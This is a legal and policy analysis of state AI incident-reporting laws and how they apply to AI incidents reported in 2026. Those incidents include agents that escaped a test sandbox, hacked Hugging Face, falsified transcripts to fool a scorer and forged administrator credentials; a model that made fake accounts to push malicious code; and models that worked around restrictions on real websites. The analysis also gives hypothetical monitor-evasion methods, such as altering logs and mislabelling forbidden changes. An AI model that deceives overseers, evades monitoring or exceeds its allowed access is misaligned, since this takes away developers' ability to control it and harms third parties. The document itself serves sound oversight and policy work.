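An event falls into the deception category only if a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The model must also do this outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

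The reporting requirement applies only to frontier models, which excludes systems trained with 10^26 operations or fewer. If a small model distilled from a frontier model repeatedly falsified its logs, the developer would not have to report it. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents involving such models anyway, but New York's reporting section has no similar clause.

The acts do not require the model to deceive on its own initiative. If an employee told a frontier model to hide a forbidden data transfer from the company's monitoring, the model would still be using deceptive techniques against its developer.

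The clause oddly defines the incident as "a frontier model that uses" such techniques, not as an event. A company that reported a model in March could argue that a second deception by the same model in May was part of the same incident. It would then not have to report the second deception, since amended reports are optional. The state could respond that each incident has its own date, which the reporting form includes.

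### Deception, error, cheating and disobedience

None of the acts defines "deceptive techniques". In ordinary usage the phrase covers ways of making someone believe something false, such as deleting log entries, giving a forbidden file a harmless name or inventing test results. It is less clear whether silence counts. A model that fails to mention a forbidden action may not have used a technique, but if an engineer asked it for a complete list of its actions, leaving that one out would be misleading.

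A coding agent that misreads a log and wrongly reports that all tests passed has made an error, but it has not used a technique to mislead anyone.

Cheating on a task doesn't always involve deception. A model told to write a sorting program might instead store the answers to the known test cases and openly explain that it did so. Arnold and Llerena describe a case reported by METR in which a model that was supposed to update a web app took a screenshot of a fake version of the app. That looks deceptive, but a model can fake its work to get a good score without trying to get around any safety control.

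A model can also ignore an instruction openly. Suppose it switched off its monitoring software and then wrote, "I disabled the monitor because it was slowing the job down." The developer would have lost an important safeguard, but the deception category would not apply because the model deceived no one. The loss-of-control category would apply only if someone died or was injured. The acts therefore leave out some very dangerous conduct when the model is open about it and no one is hurt.

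### Whether the model must intend to deceive

Courts have not yet decided whether a model must intend to mislead its developer or whether misleading behavior is enough.

The words "to subvert" suggest a purpose, which supports reading the acts to require intention. People also usually distinguish a deceptive statement from a mistaken one by what the speaker meant to do. Attributing purposes to a machine is consistent with the California and New York acts, which define an AI model partly by its "explicit or implicit objectives". If intention is required, a company would not have to report a model that misled its monitors only because of a quirk of its training.

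One argument for looking only at behavior is that "techniques" are methods, not states of mind. Another is that a state needs to know when a company's monitoring has failed, whatever the model intended. No one can reliably establish a model's intentions, so a company could dispute almost any case under a strict intention test. Arnold and Llerena warn that deception is "notoriously hard to define", especially if it depends on the intentions of AI agents.

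The two readings can lead to different results. Suppose training rewarded a model for short activity logs, and the model learned to leave out some commands. If it omits 5% of permitted and forbidden commands alike, this looks like a fault on either reading. If it omits 40 of 50 forbidden commands but only 5 of 1,000 permitted ones, the omissions systematically hide what the monitors are looking for, which would satisfy a behavioral test. Under an intention test, the company could still argue that the model had no plan to hide anything, though a court might infer a purpose from the pattern, as courts do with people.

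The behavioral reading seems better suited to a reporting law. It still excludes random errors, and it depends on evidence that engineers can collect within days.

### Deceiving users and outside testers

The deception must be "against the frontier developer". The clause does not cover a model that falsely tells a customer it has deleted their files, because the model has deceived a user. If a model hides transactions from a bank's own monitoring software, the controls belong to the bank, not the developer. The same problem arises when an AI company uses another company's model for internal work and the model deceives the staff using it.

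A developer could support this narrow reading with the definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model evading the control of its "frontier developer or user". The legislature mentioned users in that definition but not in the deception provision, which suggests that it left them out on purpose.

The clause covers deception in internal use more clearly than deception of customers. A company acts through its staff, so a model that deceives an engineer at the company that built it is deceiving its developer, even if the engineer is also the model's user.

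It is less clear whether a developer must report a model's deception of outside testers. A developer might hire a firm to check whether a new model can help make a biological weapon, and the model might deliberately give poor answers so that the firm rates it as safe. The state could argue that the firm was working for the developer and that the false result misled the developer too. If the result determined which safeguards the company applied, the test was also one of the company's controls. These arguments would be much weaker if a university had bought ordinary access to the model and tested it independently.

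The controls and monitoring could include limits on internet access, permission systems, activity logs, and other AI models that check the model's work. The words "to subvert" seem to cover failed attempts as well as successful ones. If a model forged an approval and a reviewer noticed a minute later, the company might still have to report the attempt. The company would probably reply that catching the forgery so quickly shows its controls work, but this bears more on the amount of risk than on whether the model tried to subvert them.

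### Deception during a test

SB 53's evaluation exclusion appears only in the deception category, and it covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior". That is narrower than the account in Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, which describes the law as covering a limited set of incidents "that happen outside of an evaluation".

**A test built to provoke deception.** Researchers tell a model that they will replace it tomorrow, and they leave it able to change the settings of its monitoring software. The model turns off the monitoring and denies having done so. The exclusion applies even if the result is worrying, because the researchers designed the test to find out whether the model would do this. The result might still reach the state in an internal-use summary.

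**Deception during a chemistry test.** Researchers test a model's knowledge of chemistry. The model finds the answer file, copies the answers and edits the access log to hide what it did. The exclusion should not apply, because the test was meant to measure chemistry knowledge, not deception. The company would have to report the incident if it met the other conditions.

During ordinary internal work, an engineer asks a model to make the company's training software run faster. The model makes a forbidden change to the permission system and labels it a formatting fix. The exclusion cannot apply because no evaluation is under way.

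Some tests will fall between these cases, because "this behavior" could mean deception in general or the particular deception that occurred. For example, researchers might design a test to see whether a model lies about its goals, and the model might instead forge a manager's approval to get access to the company's real servers. The company would say that the test was designed to elicit deception and the model deceived. Arnold and Llerena read the phrase more narrowly and ask whether the evaluation aimed to elicit the specific technique.

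A company could also plant a false password in its live systems to see whether a model would steal it and hide the theft. The exclusion would probably cover deception about the false password, but not about a real one that the model then found and used. The company would have a stronger claim to the exclusion if it had recorded the test's design beforehand, because without that record it could observe an embarrassing deception and only then call the work an evaluation.

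### Whether the deception shows increased catastrophic risk

The sixth condition is probably the hardest to meet. The deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", but the acts do not specify a baseline for the increase. A company could compare the risk with its last assessment, with the risk from an earlier model, or with what its engineers believed the day before.

Suppose a company believes its monitoring would miss one forbidden action in 1,000, and an incident then shows that the model can hide one in 20. The chance of missing an action is 50 times higher than the company thought. If the model could also break into power grids, the incident would be good evidence of a material increase in catastrophic risk. But the risk might still be tiny after a 50-fold increase if the model could do little harm even without monitoring.

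The condition could also perversely exclude repeated deception by a model that everyone already distrusted. A company that had already rated a model as very dangerous could say that the deception only confirmed its assessment. If a model repeatedly falsified its logs, the first incident might increase the company's estimate of the risk, but the tenth might not.

Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy when an incident injures nobody and does limited financial damage. They point out that most improvements in AI capability increase the possible consequences of a model's actions, so evidence that a model is more capable may not be enough. The deception has to be linked to a possible catastrophe. That link would usually be weak if a model hid its use of a forbidden website to format a chart, and stronger if it hid its access to the company's model weights.

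### What the company files, and when

California's 15-day reporting period starts when a company discovers an incident, but the act does not specify whether that means when the company learns what the model did or when it concludes that the legal definition applies.

Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours start with either a reasonable belief or a determination that an incident has occurred. The section does not specify which deadline controls if the two differ. The act published by the Illinois General Assembly has only the reasonable-belief test, so an Illinois company clearly cannot wait for a final determination.

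For example, engineers might find altered logs on March 1, 2027, establish on March 12 that a model altered them, and conclude on March 20 that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. In California the report could be due on March 16 if discovery means finding the logs, or on April 4 if it means reaching the final conclusion. In Illinois a regulator could argue that the company had enough facts on March 12 and had to report by March 15. The company would argue that the deadline was March 23, because it had no reason to believe before March 20 that the deception had materially increased catastrophic risk.

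In all three states, the 24-hour deadline for imminent danger applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident. If terrorists stole model weights and seemed about to use them, the theft would not count as one until someone had died or been injured, so the deadline would not yet apply. Other laws might still require a warning.

The reporting form has four fields:

- the date of the incident
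- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a "short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

A company could fill these in with a few sentences. It might write that on March 1 a model in internal use altered its activity logs to hide a forbidden action, that this deceived the company and increased catastrophic risk, and that engineers have since restricted the model. The company would not have to name the model, attach the logs, or explain how long the deception lasted or how staff found it.

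Arnold and Llerena list other questions that officials would need answered to judge an incident, including what instructions and incentives the model had, how its safeguards differed from those on public models, whether the company had seen similar behavior before, and whether any harm was continuing. The acts do not require answers to any of these.

The field for the reasons an incident qualifies is the most informative, because the company should explain there why each condition is met. It may also discourage reporting the most, because a company that completes it for a deception states in writing that its own model has demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. However, the acts provide an express good-faith defense for misleading statements but not for failing to report, so a cautious lawyer might recommend filing in a doubtful case.

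Members of the public can also file reports confidentially through the portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. An outside tester could use it to report a deception that the developer had not reported, though Cal OES can choose whether to review reports from the public.

### Whether the trigger is too narrow

Supporters of a narrow trigger worry that a broader one would give agencies more reports than they could use. If a company's AI agents completed a million tasks a day and one task in 1,000 produced a misleading log entry, a rule covering every such entry would generate 1,000 reports a day, and officials could easily miss an important one. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the legislature did not intend SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

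The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, argues for clearly scoped definitions. It accepts that near-misses and worrying signals can be relevant to safety but thinks voluntary information-sharing is generally a better way to handle them. The best argument for the evaluation exclusion is that a company required to file a report whenever a test revealed deception would have a reason to run fewer tests.

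In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that a company might not know all the facts within the 15-day reporting deadline, and asked for at least 60 days for companies to correct violations. The objection to the deadline would be reasonable if reports had to be complete, but the acts require only a short statement and let the company amend it later.

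Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that a company has to determine whether a model was deceptive, and whether the risk has increased, before it owes a report. It often cannot know either without more information. They argue that incident reporting is supposed to produce that information.

The number of conditions makes this worse. Suppose a company thinks each of three conditions has a 70% chance of being met: the model's conduct was deceptive, it was aimed at the company's controls, and it showed a material increase in risk. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all three are met is only about 34%. The company could consider each one likely and still conclude that it probably had nothing to report. The reasonable-belief tests in New York and Illinois help because the company need not be certain, but it must still reasonably believe that every condition is met.

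*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine case studies from safety-critical industries, defines incidents more broadly, as events that "did or could have caused harm." Under that definition, the theft of a dangerous model's weights would count as an incident even before anyone used them.

Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm results. More generally, they want reporting to depend on whether an event would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risk. Unexpected behavior, signs of advanced biological or cyber capabilities, and security failures could all qualify. They would keep the narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures and let companies send a simple notice first when a full report would interfere with responding to the event.

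A broader trigger would also need careful drafting. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with the federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which still lacked a settled definition of a reportable incident four years after it passed. A rule requiring companies to report anything "unexpected" could cause similar trouble, because researchers routinely see unexpected behavior from new models.

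The existing form takes only a few sentences, which weakens the best argument for a narrow trigger, that each report takes a lot of work. A better rule would require a brief notice whenever a frontier model falsified records, forged an approval or disguised an action to get around a safety control, unless it did so in a test the company had designed for that behavior. The company would not have to decide first whether catastrophic risk had increased. It could combine minor cases in a monthly notice but would have to report serious ones promptly and in more detail. Officials would still have to decide how to sort the notices, which Ziosi and colleagues already identify as one of California's important choices in implementing its law.

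## The reporting rules applied to incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly did things on real computer systems that nobody had told them to do. Four of these cases show how the definition of a critical safety incident works in practice. Only California's act was in force at the time, so no company had to report them to New York or Illinois. A similar event in 2027 would raise the same questions in all three states.

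None of the public accounts mentions a death, an injury or damage close to $1 billion, so the three kinds of critical safety incident that require harm do not apply. A developer therefore had to report an incident to California only if a frontier model had deceived the developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception also had to occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

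### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On July 16, 2026, it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. To see their full abilities, it had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, and it relied on an isolated environment without internet access to contain them. In an attempt to cheat on the test, agents running on the models reached the internet on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13.

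An unreleased research model did most of this. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which Fortune (2026) described as OpenAI's most powerful public model at the time. OpenAI says the research model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so both presumably count as frontier models.

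The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI's August 26 technical report, they also downloaded four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of internal data. The Decoder, citing Hugging Face's analysis, reports roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. In *The Courtesy Regime*, the blogger harmoniousdiscourse reports that the agents issued every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result.

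### Whether OpenAI owed California a report

In July, Arnold and Llerena concluded that state law arguably required no report. They thought the models might have used deceptive techniques, because the models had bypassed restrictions and tried to complete OpenAI's test with stolen information. But the models might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and no public information at the time showed whether they had tried to hide what they did.

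Arnold and Llerena did not think the exclusion for evaluations clearly applied, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking on a specific task in a controlled environment, not to attack a real company. Their main doubt was whether the breach met the risk condition, since it injured no one and did limited financial damage.

California officials agreed that no report was due. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53, Mission Local reported.

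Sixteen days after that hearing, two detailed investigations filled much of the gap that Arnold and Llerena had identified. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

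Many agents believed that the test's automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another, though only in small trials. OpenAI's technical report also found that models had sometimes tried to erase or alter records, which it called "deception attempts".

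This makes the case for a report considerably stronger than it was in July, but OpenAI would still have several replies. The agents were mostly trying to fool a scoring program. OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers, and Greenblatt writes that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". However, the acts refer to deception against the developer, and OpenAI learns what its models do partly through the scorer it runs.

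OpenAI could also argue that a scorer is not a control because it only measures performance, but the company uses such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs.

Another difficulty is that the agents were trying to deceive a monitor that did not exist. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained its answer. The words "to subvert" seem to cover failed attempts, so this attempt may count too, but no court has decided the point.

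The state could also argue that agents committed a separate deception when they forged administrator credentials for an internal OpenAI service in the isolated environment, because a forged credential misrepresents who is asking for access. The weakness of this argument is that it would make most hacking count as deception, since hackers routinely pose as authorized users.

According to the essay by harmoniousdiscourse, another reason why no report was due is that OpenAI had switched off the relevant controls itself, so the models did not evade a live safeguard. This is true of the filters against dangerous hacking, but the agents got around network restrictions that OpenAI had left on.

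The risk condition remains the most doubtful. OpenAI's statements support reporting the breach, which it called a "warning shot", and it wrote that current capabilities "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". It also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. But this mainly eases concern about customers' use, and the definition of catastrophic risk also covers a developer's own development and use of a model, where those protections were missing.

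OpenAI's best reply is that the breach revealed more risk because of the agents' hacking skill and teamwork. Under the acts, the question is how much risk the deception demonstrated, and the small trials in faking transcripts demonstrated much less.

The August evidence seems to slightly favor the argument that OpenAI had to file a report. The Office of Emergency Services' view does not bind the attorney general, but it would make a fine unlikely. Incident reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one as a precaution.

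Attorney General Rob Bonta has pursued OpenAI over the breach anyway. The California Department of Justice announced a subpoena in late September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and Bonta sued on November 16. The state alleges that a lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, quotes the accusation that OpenAI made agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect" users. Both articles describe a complaint about how OpenAI ran its models, which the state can make whether or not OpenAI owed a report.

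### When the deadline would have started

If OpenAI owed a report, the deadline depends on when it discovered the incident. Its staff had noticed warning signs several times before they connected their agents to Hugging Face. The table shows the deadline that each possible discovery date would set under California's 15-day rule and the 72-hour rule that New York and Illinois will apply from 2027.

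| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | 15 days later | 72 hours later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Mid-June | Around the end of May |
| June 27 | An alert about suspicious network activity, which staff traced to the hacking test | July 12 | June 30 |
| July 5 | Signs that someone had taken over an internal service with administrator rights | July 20 | July 8 |
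| July 20 | Evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face breach | August 4 | July 23 |

The May and June signs probably did not amount to reportable deception. July 5 is a more plausible starting date, because by then agents had used a forged credential to become administrators. OpenAI could answer that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board and treated the incident as an ordinary security problem. The company fixed the flaw it had found, told the software's maker about it and resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

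A report filed at the 72-hour deadline, on July 8, would have arrived three days before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, while one filed at the 15-day deadline, on July 20, would have arrived a week after the intrusion ended. The receiving agency could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the test, but an official might have asked why it was running again.

### Anthropic's report on real websites

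On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It reported that, in tests and in the company's own work, its AI model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

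In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

Anthropic almost certainly did not have to report the tip to California. Haiku models are Anthropic's smallest, so this one's training may not have exceeded 10^26 operations. Even if it did, the false tip deceived the police, and the acts cover only deception against the developer. A single spam message on a public form is also very weak evidence of catastrophic risk.

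The other actions are harder to judge because different parties may have set the restrictions. If a government website blocked automated visitors and Claude found another way in, it got around the website's controls, not Anthropic's. If Anthropic had told Claude not to submit forms and Claude submitted them openly, it disobeyed without deceiving anyone. A report would be due only if Claude had hidden its actions from Anthropic and those actions had also shown a material increase in catastrophic risk.

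A regulator could try to assess the actions together. A habit of working around restrictions across many tasks is stronger evidence of how a model might behave with access to something dangerous than a single workaround, which shows little. The acts do not clearly allow this, since they define each incident separately and apply the risk condition to the deception itself.

A broader definition also would not have addressed the delay that angered the police. California's deadline runs from discovery, so if Anthropic took two months to find the false tip, it could still have met the deadline by reporting the tip within 15 days of finding it. A company that rarely searches its records has fewer deadlines to meet because it discovers fewer incidents.

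### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. In a July 2026 test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The model had internet access during the test, and its cyber safeguards were turned off. The institute says no harm resulted.

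The public learned of the events in stages. The essay by harmoniousdiscourse describes a UK government evaluation, apparently the same one, that began on July 25 and identified 19 unsanctioned events. OpenAI mentioned the evaluation while describing its own models' conduct. It said that two of the events involved its models and the rest involved another laboratory's. That laboratory was still unnamed in early August. In October, the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* gave fuller accounts.

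This is the clearest case of deception among the four. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Creating several false identities to influence one person is a deceptive technique on any reading, including one that requires an intention to mislead.

The acts have no exemption specifically for tests run by outside bodies. They cover a developer's frontier models wherever those models are, and the exclusion for evaluations depends on what a test was designed to elicit, regardless of who designed it. The institute was testing hacking ability, so Anthropic could not easily claim that the test was designed to provoke fake accounts. Anthropic's reporting deadline would run from when it learned of the conduct, presumably from the institute.

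Anthropic might also invoke the presumption that state laws do not apply outside the state, since the conduct took place in another country under a foreign government's supervision. That presumption would be weaker here than in most cases, because the reporting duty only requires a San Francisco company to file a form in California.

The claim fails because the model deceived the maintainer of a software project, who is neither the developer nor someone working for it. Any controls the model evaded belonged to the maintainer or the institute. Anthropic therefore probably did not have to report the incident, and the same would have been true if the model had done this during Anthropic's own internal work.

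The institute's follow-up experiments produced evidence that this rule leaves out. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes it harder to know whether they would behave as well in ordinary use. An official estimating catastrophic risk would learn more from these results than from many incidents that fit the definition better.

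### OpenAI's pause in September

From September 20 to October 1, 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. The company now runs frontier training without live internet access. Its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

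The model's access was forbidden, but that alone does not place the incident in the deception category. The category does not apply if the model found an open connection and used it without disguising anything, but most of the conditions could be met if it hid its traffic from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI's description of limited access does not establish which of these happened.

A court should probably give the pause little weight as evidence that the risk had increased, since treating precautions as admissions would discourage companies from taking them. A regulator could argue that a company does not stop its most valuable work for 11 days over something trivial. OpenAI could reply that it was being careful after July and did not yet know how serious the problem was.

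In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet against the rules, but the company continued training. When it received similar news in September, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI used its own judgment and stopped its most advanced work. California's reporting rule was the same on both dates and, based on the public facts, probably didn't require a report either time.

### What voluntary disclosure shows

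The companies appear to have disclosed all four cases without being forced to by a state reporting rule, which is some evidence against the view that companies will always hide their failures. The voluntary accounts were far more detailed than the form California uses. Outside researchers read the agents' private reasoning, access that no state can demand under the present acts. Greenblatt calls this access "an excellent precedent".

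A filing could also have left the public knowing less. As harmoniousdiscourse points out, a report to California would have gone to an emergency management agency and stayed confidential. People outside government learned about the breach because two companies published accounts of it.

But OpenAI's disclosure in July was not entirely voluntary. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and, according to The Decoder, had contacted the FBI. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. If OpenAI had stayed silent, Hugging Face might well have identified OpenAI itself.

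Incidents that the victim has not noticed are a better test of whether companies disclose voluntarily. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The essay by harmoniousdiscourse reports that two of the three organizations had not noticed. The earliest case dated from April, and Anthropic published its findings on July 30. Publishing them speaks well of Anthropic, but the case also shows that such an event can remain unknown for three months, until another company's announcement prompts a review.

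At least one other case reached the public another way. Mission Local describes a Reuters report linking OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Nobody knows how many other incidents remain undisclosed. A laboratory that announces no incidents may be safer than one that announces three, or it may have searched less or disclosed less.

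Companies also control what a voluntary account covers. Three days after OpenAI's first announcement, Helen Toner, executive director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said the company should share "far more details" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). The fuller accounts arrived five weeks after the first. OpenAI chose which dates METR could examine and could redact any non-public information. METR's review did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation were.

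METR writes that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outside researchers in future, and that this concern affected some judgment calls in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

OpenAI now favors a stronger law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company had earlier opposed the act. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI described its position as part of an effort to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry", while an expert suggested that safety might be only part of the motive. Whatever its motive, a company that discloses its failures gains from a rule that makes its competitors do the same. Arnold and Llerena observe that, without such a rule, companies that volunteer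 information face more scrutiny than those that do not.

### What Arnold and Llerena would change, and at what cost

Arnold and Llerena propose a test based on whether an event changes the government's or the public's understanding of the risk. Under that test, deception and loss of control would still be enough to require a report, but they would no longer be necessary. The Hugging Face breach, the UK test and the September incident would all probably qualify as signs of advanced hacking ability or of a security failure. The false police tip is less certain to qualify, though Anthropic might have to report the wider pattern of workarounds.

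They would also shift the focus of transparency laws from released models to the most capable unreleased ones. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach was more capable than anything OpenAI sold, had fewer restrictions and was never meant for customers. A law centered on release would have covered it late or not at all.

Legislators cannot predict which events will matter in two years, so Arnold and Llerena would give agencies narrow authority to adjust the reporting categories by rule. Agencies could remove some events once researchers understand them. They would also get investigative powers, because the important questions often become clear only after an incident. In July these included how OpenAI had detected the breach and whether the company had seen similar behavior before. OpenAI disclosed in August that it had.

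Finally, they want governments to be able to warn vulnerable companies, for example when AI agents exploit a flaw in software that thousands of companies use. They suggest third-party auditors could do much of the fact-finding. California recently enacted two laws that might help. The governor describes one as a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems and the other as a state registry of AI auditors. The recommendations the state published on November 18 also call for expanded incident reporting, after "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped their testing environments.

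Filing more reports would probably take little work. Anthropic's review found three cases of unauthorized access to outsiders' systems in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. A rule that covered only such access would have required three short notices, while a rule that covered every unexpected action would require many more.

Finding and explaining incidents takes more work. METR's investigation took three researchers six days on OpenAI's premises and used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, and it examined only part of what happened. A state could not reasonably require that much work for every incident. Arnold and Llerena would let companies start with a simple notice, and would also allow longer deadlines for events that do not need an urgent response from the police or other authorities.

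Investigative powers also carry risks. Engineers may write less candidly about a failure if they expect the attorney general to read their messages, and the same records could help someone repeat an attack. Arnold and Llerena propose clear rules on confidentiality. The harmoniousdiscourse essay describes a stronger protection in American aviation, where pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish them, rather than to the regulator that licenses them. The California office that receives incident reports also cannot sue over them, but the act gives companies no immunity for what they report.

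The most serious drawback of a reporting duty that starts on discovery is that it discourages developers from looking for incidents. Under such a duty, Anthropic would have had three reports to file because it checked 141,006 runs, and none if it had checked nothing. An incident rule would need minimum requirements like those Arnold and Llerena want for risk assessments, such as a duty to monitor any test in which a model's safeguards are off. OpenAI had monitors of this kind in July but did not run them on the tests in question. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

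## What self-improvement means and how far it has gone

The companies behind the incidents of 2026 also use their models to build better ones. People call this self-improvement, a term they use for four different situations. People do less and less of the work from the first situation to the third. The fourth concerns whether progress keeps getting faster.

### Four meanings of the term

**AI tools that speed up human researchers.** An engineer whose training run has crashed might ask a coding assistant to find the fault, but the engineer decides what to do about it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes several teams that held office hours for researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

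A researcher might ask an AI agent to complete a whole research task, such as finding out whether a new way of filtering data improves a small model. The agent writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result. OpenAI calls a system a "research intern" if it can carry out well-defined tasks like this under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It announced in September that it had reached its goal of building one.

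**A system that runs the research cycle with little human direction** would choose the questions as well as answer them. OpenAI has not reached this stage. Between January and August, its researchers used agents more in every category of research work, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' output. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though it expects that system to work under human supervision.

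In a **recursive process**, each generation of AI shortens the time to the next. Suppose a company takes 12 months to build a model, which then helps build its successor in eight. If every later generation also takes eight months, progress is faster than before but steady. If later generations instead take five, three and then two months, the process is recursive.

Full automation would not guarantee a recursive process, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. The gaps between improvements could also shrink while people still make the main decisions. In May, METR (2026) criticized the argument in an earlier Anthropic risk report for missing the possibility that AI might substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

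None of the four requires a model to change its own weights while it is running. A model can write the code and choose the data for a successor without changing its own weights. A model that did update its weights as it worked might learn one customer's filing system and contribute nothing to AI research. A law aimed at models that "modify themselves" could therefore miss most of what the companies are doing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists what counts as AI-driven self-improvement among the questions regulators need to settle.

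### Why faster tasks do not speed up research by as much

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 60 spent writing code and analyzing results and 40 spent waiting for experiments to run. Now suppose AI makes the coding and analysis ten times faster.

| | Without AI | AI does the coding and analysis ten times faster | AI also halves the experiments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and analysis | 60 days | 6 days | 6 days |
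| Running experiments | 40 days | 40 days | 20 days |
| Total | 100 days | 46 days | 26 days |
| Overall speed-up | None | About 2.2 times | About 3.8 times |

The speed-up is 1 / (0.4 + 0.6/10), or about 2.2 times. Even if the coding and analysis took no time, the project would still need 40 days, so the speed-up could never exceed 2.5 times.

Experiments' share of the project has also risen from 40% to 87%. OpenAI expects this pattern in its own work, with the tasks hardest to automate taking up more of researchers' effort and limiting further progress. It adds that computing power may also become a tighter limit. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, make the same point about science in general.

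The last column of the table shows that once coding is fast, choosing experiments well, so that fewer are needed to reach the same result, increases the overall pace more than coding even faster.

### How many research tasks agents finish

OpenAI's follow-up report of November 18, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents working without human help complete the tasks its researchers give them. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

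Coding agents' estimated success rate varies widely with the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

This variation makes the trend harder to interpret, because the mix of tasks changed during the year. If researchers split their requests evenly between monitoring and serving code, agents would succeed 52% of the time. If they learned to send 80% monitoring and 20% serving code, the rate would rise to 68% even if the agents had not improved. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the increase.

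Spending on agents has grown even faster than their success rate. The median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October, at list prices. Emberson finds a similar pace in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. But spending doesn't measure research output, because a researcher can easily spend $2,400 on work that nobody uses.

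The Rundown AI describes interviews in which OpenAI researchers complained about "AI slop" and the agents' research judgment. The researchers said that the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed had come from people, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate key insights for training the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

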